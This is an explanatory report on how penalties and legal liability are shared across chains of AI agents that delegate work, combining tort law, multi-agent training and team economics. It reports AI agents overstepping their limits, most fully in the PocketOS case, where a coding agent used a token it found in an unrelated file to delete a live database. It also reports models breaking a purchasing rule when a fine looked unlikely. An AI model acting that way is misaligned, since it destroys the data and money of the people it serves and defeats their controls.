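# Shared penalties across chains of delegating AI agents

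## What is a delegation chain, and what does it mean to penalise all of it?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal over many steps. It picks an action, uses a tool or website, reads the result and picks the next action. Many agents can also hand work to other agents. A delegation chain forms when a user gives a task to one agent and it passes all or part of that task to another, which may do the same. Different companies may run the agents in a chain, and when the chain causes harm, it may be impossible to tell which agent went wrong.

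A shared penalty is a loss that falls on several members of a chain because of one harmful outcome, whoever caused it. The loss may be money, as when a court orders three companies to pay for one accident, or a lower training score, which developers give to a whole team of agents when the team's result is bad. Economists have studied shared penalties in tort law, which decides who compensates the victims of accidents, and computer scientists have studied them in multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn together from rewards. Few researchers have tested shared penalties on real chains of AI agents, so most of the evidence on their effects comes from theory, from people and firms, or from simpler learning systems.

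### How one agent hands work to another

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), describes a simple case in which agent A delegates a task to B, and B passes part of it to C. A has an agreement with B, and B has one with C, but A and C may have none. B may even prefer to hide C from A. In practice, A can often only check how well B checks C, for instance by asking B for signed reports on C's work.

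One agent can hand work to another through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that Google announced in April 2025. An agent that offers a service publishes an "Agent Card", a file that lists its skills, its address and how to log in. Another agent, the client, reads the card, logs in and sends a message. The remote agent answers at once or opens a task, which can pause for more information before it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. It returns the output as a document or a data file. The client sees only what the remote agent returns and nothing of its reasoning, memory or tools (Rijo, 2026, *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*), so it may never learn that the remote agent gave part of the job to someone else.

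How common such chains are between companies is unclear. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that over 150 organisations back the standard and that it is used in production in supply chains and financial services. A month later, Dougherty (2026) wrote in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)* that usage remained low and that the most advanced multi-agent work still ran on a single machine. Both can be true, since an organisation can back a standard without sending much traffic through it. A company that runs every agent in a chain pays the whole of any fine anyway, so only the training version of the problem arises inside one company, and the legal version arises only when a chain includes at least two.

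### Who stands behind each agent

Software does not pay damages, so the people and companies behind it have to pay any money penalty. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the developer, who trains the model; one or more deployers, who adapt it to a purpose; the user, who puts it to work; and the recipient, who feels the effects but had no part in producing them. The operator is the person or company that runs an agent and is legally responsible for it. Depending on the arrangement, that may be a deployer or a business user.

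Developers know their model's weaknesses but not what people will do with it, while users know the job but may never hear about the weaknesses. Reed and colleagues conclude that placing every obligation on one party makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. That objection is fair, but it also applies to a shared penalty, which penalises everyone in the chain for matters partly outside their control, though in smaller amounts.

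The case for sharing penalties depends more on who has an incentive to improve. Many multi-agent systems have an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task and assigns the pieces to subagents. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that holding only the orchestrator liable gives nobody an incentive to improve the subagents.

### Why the origin of an error gets lost

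Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a chain of four agents to analyse company accounts and planted 346 false figures in the first agent's output. In their illustration, the first agent reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The second agent uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% annual rise. The third writes of "significant cost headwinds". The fourth, a reviewer with no access to the source documents, approves the report as well reasoned, although its argument rests on the false figure.

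The researchers asked GPT-4o to flag suspicious claims at each stage without giving it the correct figures. It caught 72.0% of the planted errors after the first agent and 50.9% after the last. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, which is now a very old model, and a stronger model caught 87.0% at the first stage, so the exact rates will be out of date. The mechanism probably still holds, because even an excellent reviewer cannot check a figure against a document it does not have.

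Real failures look similar. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate the complete logs of 95 failed multi-agent runs. The fault typically entered 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap before it showed was another 67% of the run. In 37 of the 88 runs that humans had also labelled, the model placed the origin before the step the humans had marked as decisive. This is partly because the humans were looking for the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, while Wang and colleagues wanted the earliest step that led to it. A court would have to choose between the same two definitions, and its choice could change which operator it holds responsible.

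Two other findings from the same logs make it harder to blame a single agent. In 72% of the failed runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Later agents therefore had a chance to stop a mistake they had not made, which is a reason to consider more than the agent that made it. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a model provider's content filter crashed the orchestrator, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

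A penalty that depends only on the final result ignores how each agent in the chain affected it. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that an agent may pass on a wrong answer, correct it, or replace a right answer with a wrong one. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Local Errors to System Failures* that a score for the outcome doesn't show which agents made the error worse and which reduced it.

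Some of the loss comes from bad record-keeping. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, connected several of their agents through A2A and found that the handoff did not include the identity of the person asking or enough provenance (a record of where an answer came from) for a second person to check the result. They wrote their own extension, as they describe in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a contractual fix called a liability firebreak, which is a point in the chain where an agent must either accept liability for everything downstream or stop and ask the human.

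### Three routes from a penalty to behaviour

A penalty can change what agents do because the operator loses money, because the agent's training score falls, or because the agent reads about the penalty in its instructions. These mechanisms are different, and we can learn little about one from evidence about another, but people often conflate them.

Tort law works by making the operator pay damages. The operator can then switch to a better model, add a check at the handoff, choose another subcontractor or withdraw the service, whether or not the agent has any information about the penalty.

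In training, the developer penalises a bad result by giving it a lower score, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the behaviour behind that result less likely. With a shared reward, every agent in the team gets the same score, regardless of what it did. Working out how much each agent or action contributed is called the credit assignment problem. One textbook answer is the difference reward, which is the team's result minus the result the team would have had if the agent had acted in some default way.

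Developers of language-model agents have tried several arrangements:

- Some let only one member learn. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes Puppeteer, whose orchestrator learns from the team's outcome while its subagents stay frozen. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 also trains the main agent and holds the subagents fixed.
- *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains the main agent and the subagents together, but with exceptions to the shared score. A subagent whose report helped does not suffer from a bad team result, and one whose report did damage gains nothing from a good one.
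- In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), reward travels backward along the sequence. Each agent keeps a fraction and passes the rest to the agent that acted before it.

A court's award does none of this by itself. It reaches a model's training only if somebody decides to turn it into a score.

An agent may also learn of the penalty by reading about it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that competent agents will respond to liability if they know about it and it affects their goals. Experiments so far are less encouraging. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve models a purchasing job and a rule that required certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. Gemini 3 Flash complied every time when given only the rule, but its compliance fell to 34% when the prompt added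 that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Five of the twelve models stayed at 100%.

I would not count that drop against the claim that agents respond to incentives.

A model that can save $2,400 for certain by breaking a rule, and is unlikely to be fined $2,400 for it, will break the rule if it compares the expected amounts. If this pattern carries over to chains, an agent told that it will bear a third of a loss may treat that share as the price of breaking the rule.

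Other experiments found that agents hardly responded to penalties. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used a game in which four players put tokens into a common pot. Each token returned 0.4 to every player, so giving helped the group but left the giver worse off. The option to punish others raised people's final-round contributions by about twelve tokens out of twenty, but slightly lowered those of language-model agents. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, ran a simulated town of Grok agents and sanctioned those that committed crimes. In one of their studies, the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. However, 54 of the 57 sanctions went to a single agent whose prompt pushed it towards crime, so the result mostly describes one offender. The study also didn't make owners pay for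 their agents' crimes, and an owner who had to pay could have rewritten the prompt.

### Operators A, B and C

To compare the legal rules, suppose operators A, B and C run successive agents in a chain that arranges freight. A's agent takes the order, B's prepares the customs papers and C's looks up the tariff codes. A failure causes a $90,000 loss to a third party, such as the buyer waiting for the goods.

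Each operator can take care, meaning any costly step that makes harm less likely, such as testing, checking or refusing a task. Taking care costs each operator $2,000. If all three take care, the chance of failure is 1%, and each operator who doesn't adds 5 percentage points.

One lapse therefore adds 0.05 × $90,000 = $4,500 of expected harm and saves $2,000, so care is worth taking. Care and expected harm together total $6,900 ($6,000 plus $900) with three careful operators, compared with $14,400, all of it expected harm, with three careless ones. If care cost each operator $5,000 instead, it would cost more than the expected harm it prevents, and a penalty that forced operators to take it would be over-deterrence. Over-deterrence also includes penalties that stop an activity worth more than the harm it risks.

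The example treats all lapses as equal, but lapses in a real chain may not be. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, an automatic check after the first agent caught 75.4% of the false figures, and the check before the last agent caught 10.7%.

### Who pays the $90,000?

The law has to settle who is liable and then how much each liable party owes. Under strict liability, a party must pay for harm it caused, however careful it was. Under negligence, only those who took less than the required care must pay, so somebody has to determine who was negligent.

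Under several liability, each liable party owes only its own share of the loss. Under joint and several liability ("joint liability" here), the victim can collect the whole loss from any one of them. A party that has paid more than its share may then have a right of contribution, which lets it recover the excess from the others. That right is worth little against a party that is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay what a court could order. Gabison and Xian expect courts to fall back on joint liability when they cannot disentangle the causes of a harm, which could happen often given how errors travel along a chain.

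Economists also consider two rules that do not divide the loss among the parties. Under a full-harm rule, each party pays for the whole harm, so total payments exceed it. Under a marginal-harm rule, each party pays for the harm its own lapse added, given what the others did.

Suppose B alone lapses and the failure happens:

| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, several liability in equal shares | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
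| Strict, joint liability, victim collects from A | $90,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The same, after contribution in equal shares | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Negligence | $0 | $90,000 | $0 |
| Full-harm rule | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Marginal-harm rule | $0 | $75,000 | $0 |

The amount is $75,000 because B's lapse accounts for five of the six percentage points of risk. It is paid 6% of the time, so the expected payment is $4,500, which equals the expected harm that B added.

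Now suppose A, B and C split the bill equally, and B is deciding whether to take care. A lapse by B still adds $4,500 of expected harm, but it raises B's own expected bill by only 0.05 × $30,000 = $1,500. A and C bear the other $3,000. Since care costs $2,000, B expects to come out $500 ahead by skipping it. This is free riding, which means saving effort because most of the resulting loss falls on others.

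A and C face the same calculation, and its result doesn't depend on what the other two operators do. If all three skip care, the chance of failure is 16% and each expects to pay $4,800. If all three took care, each would expect to spend $2,300: $2,000 on care and $300 on its share of the remaining risk. Joint liability doesn't change these figures as long as every operator can pay and contribution claims bring each one's share back to a third.

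## Who pays today when a chain of AI agents causes harm?

The rules that would apply to A, B and C depend on who suffered the loss, what kind of loss it was and where the victim sues. In the European Union, a person injured by a defective agent will soon be able to collect full compensation from any one of the liable companies, but a business that has only lost money can't use that rule. In the United States, the same victim might be able to collect the whole loss from one company in one state, but only that company's share in another.

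### The European rule for defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, requires member states to make companies pay for damage that their defective products cause. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed from 9 December. Products that reach the market earlier stay under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software.

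The EU Product Liability Directive's new definition of a product includes software. Recital 13, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the directive's articles, treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers (DataGuidance, *EU: Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal*). Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

Liability is strict, but the victim still has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. In judging this, the court must consider how other products likely to be used with it could affect it, which matters for an agent built to work with other agents. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The court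 must then presume it, and the defendant can try to rebut the presumption.

The companies that may have to pay are:

- the manufacturer, which includes a company that sells someone else's product under its own name;
- the manufacturer of a defective component that made the whole product defective;
- if the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative, or the warehouse and dispatch company if it has neither;
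- anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service;
- a distributor, and in some cases an online marketplace, that fails to identify one of the others within a month of the victim's request.

An operator that simply runs another company's agent, without changing or rebranding it, isn't on this list.

The list's reach down a delegation chain is less clear. A component can be a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions, so C's tariff lookup could be a component of B's customs agent. B would then be liable for C's defect as well as its own if B had authorised or consented to the connection. B plainly did so if its developers connected the two. But if B's agent found C's Agent Card and hired C by itself, the Directive's wording supports two readings. B's lawyers could argue that nobody at B had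 agreed to use C, and the victim's lawyers could answer that a company which lets its agent choose subcontractors has consented to its choices.

When two or more companies are liable for the same damage, Article 12(1) makes them jointly liable, and Article 14 lets a company that pays the victim pursue the others under national law. No company can limit its liability to the victim by contract, or reduce it because a third party also contributed to the damage.

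The right to pursue the others has one exception. A manufacturer that builds another company's software into its product can agree by contract not to recover from that company. This waiver is valid if the software company was a small enterprise or a microenterprise when it put the software on the market. The exception changes the incentives in the freight example, where contribution brought each operator's share back to a third. Suppose C is a small company and B has waived its right against C. If the victim collects from B, C pays nothing. C saves $2,000 by skipping care and owes damages only if the victim claims against it directly. The waiver protects a small developer from a bill that could ruin it, but also removes much of its reason to test its software.

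The $90,000 freight loss would fall outside the Directive altogether. Only natural persons can claim, and only for these kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the victim used it exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim didn't use for professional purposes.

The Directive also excludes damage to the defective product itself. It does not cover a buyer's losses from late delivery, even if the buyer is a consumer. If a similar chain of agents sent a patient the wrong medicine and the patient fell ill as a result, the patient could claim the resulting losses in full from any liable company. Businesses have to rely on their contracts and on national negligence law, both of which the Directive leaves in place.

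### In the United States it depends on the state

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a $100,000 loss to show how far the US rules differ. A jury finds the victim 1% at fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poor defendant 98%. Under joint liability, the victim can collect $99,000 from the rich defendant. Under several liability, the rich defendant owes only $1,000, and the victim has to get the other $98,000 from the poor defendant, who may not have it.

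Many states fall between full joint liability and purely several liability. Some apply joint liability only to a defendant whose share of the fault passes a threshold, usually 50% or 51%, though Pennsylvania's is 60%. Nevada and Oregon generally use several liability for negligence but keep joint liability for some kinds of pollution. Connecticut and Oregon have rules that divide an uncollectible share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault.

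The victim's own fault also affects the award. Some states reduce the award by the victim's percentage of fault, while others award nothing once that percentage reaches a threshold. Under the oldest rule, a victim with any fault at all gets nothing.

Colorado's 2026 AI law divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed, as in several liability. The rule is narrow, covering discrimination claims over important decisions that automated systems materially influenced.

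Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316), a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law applies from 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. A defendant can still dispute that it caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and can still present evidence that another person or company was at fault. In a chain, A can no longer say "our agent did it by itself", but it can say that B's operator was careless. AB 316 therefore keeps the blame among people and companies, but does not decide how they divide it.

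Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition regulator, made a similar point at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson compared agents to tools and said that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He suggested that companies describe agents in human-sounding language to escape liability, and said that existing law should be tried before anyone writes new law. Within days, reports confirmed that the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, partly over agents that had acted outside their test environments.

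A regulator's remarks don't bind a court dividing a loss between private companies. The comparison with tools works best when one company gave one instruction, and it doesn't carry over to every branch of law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee the same week that hacking laws are a poor fit for agents, because the main federal statute requires a person to have gained access intentionally.

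Some plaintiffs have also sued the companies that supply the AI technology. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses the lawsuits against Character Technologies, whose companion chatbots allegedly encouraged self-harm. In one of them, *A.F. v. Character Technologies*, the plaintiffs also sued Google, as the technology's provider, for both strict liability and negligence. A complaint doesn't establish that a supplier is liable, and these cases concern a chatbot and its supplier, not agents that delegate to each other. But a victim of A's agent could make the same kind of claim against the company that supplied A's model.

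### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the side of Railway, the company that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

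There was only one agent, so this wasn't strictly a delegation chain, but four companies had a part in the outcome. PocketOS set the task, Cursor made the coding agent, Anthropic made the model inside it (Claude Opus 4.6), and Railway ran the servers.

The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing, when a credential didn't match. It looked for another way in and found an API token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent used it to delete a storage volume that held the live data. Railway's system carried out the deletion in nine seconds without requiring confirmation, and the backups disappeared from view along with the data.

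The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy of the data, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the missing data from its own disaster backups. The Tom's Hardware article *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reproduced Crane's 27 April post announcing the recovery.

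At least three of the four companies could have prevented this. PocketOS kept a powerful token where its agent could read it. Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying live systems. Railway let people undo a volume deletion within 48 hours if they made it through its website, but not if software made it. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to deletions made by software.

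Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access, but according to Abdelwahab, Railway also offered tokens with narrower access, though the process for creating a token didn't make it obvious which to choose. The disagreement would matter in court, because PocketOS would look more careless if it could have picked a safer token.

Crane's strongest evidence against Cursor is the agent's "confession", in which it listed the safety rules it had broken, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. A language model asked to explain its past behaviour writes a plausible explanation, which may not be true. Also, the rule it quoted prohibits destructive commands to git, a tool that tracks changes in code. Deleting a storage volume is worse, but it isn't a git command, so Cursor's lawyers would argue that the rule didn't cover it.

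### Who could the rental businesses have made pay?

Even if the new European rules had been in force, the rental businesses would have received no compensation under them, because the businesses aren't natural persons and they used the lost data for work.

The first claims would be under contract. The businesses pay PocketOS for a service that it failed to provide, so they could claim against PocketOS, which could then claim against Cursor and Railway under its own contracts. How much anyone recovered would depend on the terms, and software companies often cap their liability.

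To recover money directly from Cursor or Railway, the businesses would probably have to prove negligence, and many US courts refuse to award damages for purely financial losses caused by negligence. If a court did allow the claim and California law applied, neither Cursor nor Anthropic could defend itself by arguing that the agent had acted on its own, but both could point to the exposed token and Railway's missing confirmation step. Ferguson's comparison with tools would help the businesses less, because nobody had told the agent to delete anything.

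To see how the choice of rule matters, suppose a rental business lost $100,000, and PocketOS was 40% at fault, Cursor 30% and Railway 30%. These shares are invented, and Anthropic is assigned none to keep the arithmetic simple. PocketOS can pay only $10,000.

| Rule | PocketOS pays | Cursor pays | Railway pays | Rental business receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $10,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 |
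| Several, with the missing share divided between the others | $10,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint liability only for a defendant above 50% of the fault | $10,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| Joint liability, business collects from Railway | $0 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| The same, after contribution, with the missing share divided | $10,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 | $100,000 |

The second and last rows have the same final outcome, but under joint liability Railway has to pursue the companies that haven't paid, whereas under several liability the rental business has to.

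The victim gains nothing from the threshold rule here because no defendant is more than 50% at fault. That could happen often in a chain, since the more companies share the fault, the less likely any one of them is to have most of it. A rule that legislators wrote with two defendants in mind may therefore have the same effect as several liability when there are five.

### Where jurors put the agent's share of the blame

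All of these rules start with percentages of fault, which juries usually set in the United States. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to those percentages when people want to blame the AI system itself. They recruited 199 people in the United States through the research recruitment website Prolific and registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant judged two of four stories about accidental harm involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

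The participants divided the fault three times. In the first round they could assign it to the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. Before the second round the researchers told them that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, so they had to divide 100% among the other three. In the third round they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and an on-screen calculator showed the result as they typed.

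In the first round, 36% of the participants assigned the AI system some fault in at least one story. They did so more often when the deployer had helped cause the harm. In the data-loss story, the closest to what happened to PocketOS, 37% of the answers blamed the AI, compared with 10% in the story about the weight-loss plan.

The researchers then checked where the AI's share of the blame went in the second round. If a deployer should answer for its AI, the deployer's share should rise by the AI's full earlier share. It rose by less than that in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). The rest of the AI's share went to the user alone in 31 of these answers, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17.

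The 73% figure depends heavily on that starting assumption. Three participants began with the same answer for the leaked manuscript, which was 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI:

| Second-round answer | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First participant | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% |

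The first participant moved all of the AI's share to the deployer. The second only scaled up the three remaining shares so that they added to 100. The third cut the deployer's share and raised the other two. The 73% includes people like the second participant, who didn't change their minds about relative fault. If you count only people like the third, the figure falls to 27% (26 of 95 answers).

Even the lower figure may be partly noise. People who answer the same question twice often change their answers a little, and the study had no group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list. The participants also decided alone, whereas jurors deliberate together. The study shows that a deployer doesn't automatically inherit the blame people put on its AI, but how often that blame ends up with the user or the victim is less certain.

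Nguyen and colleagues use the result to argue for joint liability. Users usually have less money than deployers, so when jurors shift blame from an AI to its user, several liability may leave the victim unable to collect the user's share. Joint liability would let the victim collect that share from the deployer, as long as the jury also found the deployer at fault. They propose it for harms that can't be divided between causes, where two or more parties deployed or used generative AI carelessly.

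The third round found little sign that jurors who know the rule will invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. People who were taught about joint liability were 0.6 percentage points more likely to find the deployer at least 1% at fault, with a margin of error of about seven points either way. Across all four rules tested, the average shift in the victim's favour was 3.9 points. A few individuals moved much further. One raised the deployer's share of the fault from 10% to 51%, just enough to trigger a 51% threshold, and justified it with an assumption that wasn't in the story.

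As the researchers acknowledge, the proposal does nothing when the blame moves to the victim alone. It also does nothing when the jury assigns the deployer no fault. The kidnapping and weight-loss stories were written so that the deployer hadn't caused the harm, and around nine in ten of the participants assigned to test joint liability on those stories gave the deployer 0% of the fault.

The more important gap for delegation chains is that the study covered only one deployer and one user. The researchers set aside how a deployer and the developer of its model should share the cost, reasoning that companies can settle this in their contracts. In a longer chain, A and C may have no contract with each other.

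### Proposals for dividing the bill

Another approach is to treat the agent as the deployer's employee. Under US law, an employer is liable for an employee's whole share of the fault, whether the state uses joint or several liability. Courts can also add the employee's share to the employer's own when deciding whether the employer passes a threshold for joint liability. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the jury found an employee 19% at fault and the employer 45%. The combined 64% passed the state's 60% threshold, so the employer was jointly liable. Under this approach, a deployer would be liable for its agent's whole share of the fault. But courts would still have to decide whose employee a subagent is when B's agent hired it to do a job for A.

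Yao argues that courts should look at the stage at which the work went wrong. When a person sets a goal and the agent chooses the steps, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, and liability depends on who controlled what. Yao uses the term "autonomous drift" for cases where the agent departs from what the user agreed to without checking first. Yao compares these cases to an employee acting on their own business, for which the employer may not be liable, and to strict liability for a defective product.

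One of Yao's examples shows how hard it can be to separate the two. A man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had clearly authorised it to contact people and had never approved a sponsorship, but the agent could have read his request as permission to arrange whatever got him in.

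On this approach, the PocketOS job would have begun as contracting and turned into drift when the agent went looking for a token. That suggests liability lies more with the companies that built the agent than with PocketOS. It leaves open how a court should treat Railway, which neither gave the agent its task nor built it. Yao's categories describe the relationship between one person and one agent, so a court dealing with a chain would have to repeat the analysis at every handoff, and would need a record of each.

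### The case for several liability

Joint liability can make a company pay far more than its share of the fault. The defendant in the $100,000 example was 1% at fault but paid $99,000 because it was rich. A claimant who can choose whom to collect from will choose whoever has money, so what a defendant pays may depend more on its wealth than on how careless it was.

This objection is stronger in a delegation chain than in most accidents. Two companies that build a bridge together can inspect each other's work, but A may not know that C exists. If B and C have no money, A pays for the lapse of a company it never chose. Under several liability, A can estimate its exposure from its own conduct, which makes that exposure easier to insure. Nguyen and colleagues accept that joint liability could be costly for small and medium-sized developers and slow their innovation, but they think stronger incentives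 for safety are worth it.

When a share of the damages can't be collected, someone has to bear the loss, and under several liability that is the victim. The companies in a chain are usually better able to reduce this risk than a stranger the chain injures, since they can at least ask their partners who else is involved and whether those parties can pay.

That makes joint liability more attractive for strangers than for customers. A large company that hires a chain of agents can read the contracts, ask who the subcontractors are and negotiate over what happens if one of them fails. If it didn't, there seems to be little reason for A to cover C's share. The rental businesses fall between the two groups. They chose PocketOS, but Crane wrote that they had no idea a failure like this was possible, and a small car-rental company could hardly have audited the access tokens of its software supplier's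 hosting company.

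## Why does splitting a penalty weaken care, and what restores it?

When A, B and C split the $90,000 loss equally, each does better by skipping the $2,000 of care, and no unequal split would make all three careful. A lapse raises the chance of failure by 5 percentage points, so care is worth its cost only to an operator who would owe at least $40,000 after a failure (0.05 × $40,000 = $2,000). Three such shares would total $120,000, which is more than the $90,000 loss. A court could make A and B careful by charging them $45,000 each, but C would then owe nothing and skip care.

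Holmstrom (1982) proved a general version of this result in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, for teams whose members share what they produce. A shared penalty has the same structure because a harm reduces the value of what a chain produces.

### Why no exact division works

Suppose each member of a team chooses how much effort to put in, and the team's output depends only on those efforts. Outsiders can see the output but not each member's effort, so pay can depend only on the output. The members' pay adds up exactly to the output, which economists call balancing the budget. The members are risk-neutral, meaning they care about their average pay and not about how uncertain it is. Effort is efficient when output minus the total cost of effort is as large as possible.

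The proof is by contradiction. It follows *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), lecture notes that fill in the gaps in Holmstrom's proof.

1. At the efficient level, the last bit of each member's effort adds as much to output as it costs. If it added more, extra effort would be worthwhile, and if it added less, the member should do less.
2. A member who slacks just enough to cut output by $1 therefore saves about $1 of effort.
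3. To deter this, the contract must cut that member's pay by at least about $1 when output falls by $1.
4. Nobody can tell who slacked, so the contract must cut every member's pay by that much. In a team of n people, total pay must fall by about n dollars.
5. But output fell by only $1, and total pay always equals output, so total pay fell by exactly $1. With two or more members, that is a contradiction.

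Let s_i(x) be member i's pay when output is x, and let x* be the efficient output. To deter all n members from shirking that lowers output by ε, each member's loss in pay, s_i(x*) − s_i(x* − ε), must be at least about ε, so the losses must total at least about nε. But if the members' pay always adds up to exactly the output, their losses total only ε.

A shorter argument uses calculus. Each member's pay would have to rise by a dollar for every extra dollar of output, but the n members' increases must add up to one dollar. Border calls this a fake proof because it only rules out contracts under which pay changes smoothly, and a contract could also cut someone's pay sharply when output misses a target. The longer proof covers those contracts too. When the members divide output exactly, a sharp loss for one is a gain for another, and a member who gains from a shortfall has no reason to prevent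 it.

The theorem assumes that effort can be adjusted in small steps. In the freight example, care is all or nothing. If it cost $1,400 instead of $2,000, an equal split would be enough, because a lapse would still add $1,500 to the bill of the operator who lapsed. With three operators, an equal split secures any care that costs less than a third of the harm it prevents, and with ten the limit is a tenth. So splitting a penalty does little to discourage the cheapest and most valuable precautions in a short chain, but in a long chain it will discourage many that are worth taking.

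### A group penalty larger than the loss

Holmstrom's remedy is to drop the requirement that the team's total pay equal its output. Suppose three people can produce $900 together, and the effort costs each of them $200. A contract pays each person $290 if output reaches $900 and nothing if it falls short. If the other two do their work, the third would save at most $200 by slacking but lose $290, so the third works too.

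The money the members give up has to go to somebody else. Holmstrom concluded that an owner outside the team can run a scheme that doesn't balance, which the members can't do for themselves. He expected firms with such an owner to have an advantage over partnerships that share out everything they earn.

*Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) describes weaknesses in this remedy. If output is only $880, the contract requires the members to give up all of it, but they would all rather tear up the contract and share the money. Owing the money to an outsider makes the threat believable, because the outsider will object if they try. But the outsider then profits from a shortfall and may try to cause one.

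Everybody working is an equilibrium under the contract, meaning that nobody gains by changing their choice alone, but everybody idling can also be one. If you expect a colleague to slack, you expect the target to be missed whatever you do, so your own effort seems wasted.

Whoever imposes the penalty may also be unwilling to punish people who did nothing wrong. Li and Schnedler (2024), in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, model a manager who wants to blame only a person who caused the failure. At most one team member can have caused it, but the manager can't tell which one, so she blames nobody. The members foresee this, and none of them works. Naming one person as responsible in advance solves the problem, but only if the manager can't punish the others. The named person then has a reason to ask for help, and the team succeeds if the others are willing to give it.

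A liability firebreak similarly concentrates responsibility on one party. Li and Schnedler's result suggests that it could work better than blaming the whole chain where courts or regulators hesitate to punish the innocent. The result also shows that the party at the firebreak would need a way to get the others to take care. A can require care in its contract with B but may have no influence over C.

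### Punishing one member at random, or all but one

Rasmusen found that exact division can work if the members are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a certain amount to a gamble with the same average. The contract punishes a shortfall with a lottery. Under a "scapegoat" contract, one randomly chosen member pays a penalty to the others, who split it. Under a "massacre" contract, everyone pays except one randomly chosen member, who takes everything.

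Suppose three people normally produce $900 and take $300 each. If one of them slacks, that person saves $80 of effort and output falls to $810. Each has $600 in savings that they could lose under the contract.

| Contract | What the members get when output is $810 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | $270 each | $270 |
| Scapegoat | one loses $600, two get $705 each | $270 |
| Massacre | two lose $600 each, one gets $2,010 | $270 |

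Every row adds up to $810, so the budget balances. A risk-neutral person looks only at the average, which is $30 lower than before, and slacks to save $80. A risk-averse person would have to give up a certain $300 for a gamble that could cost $600, and may decide not to slack.

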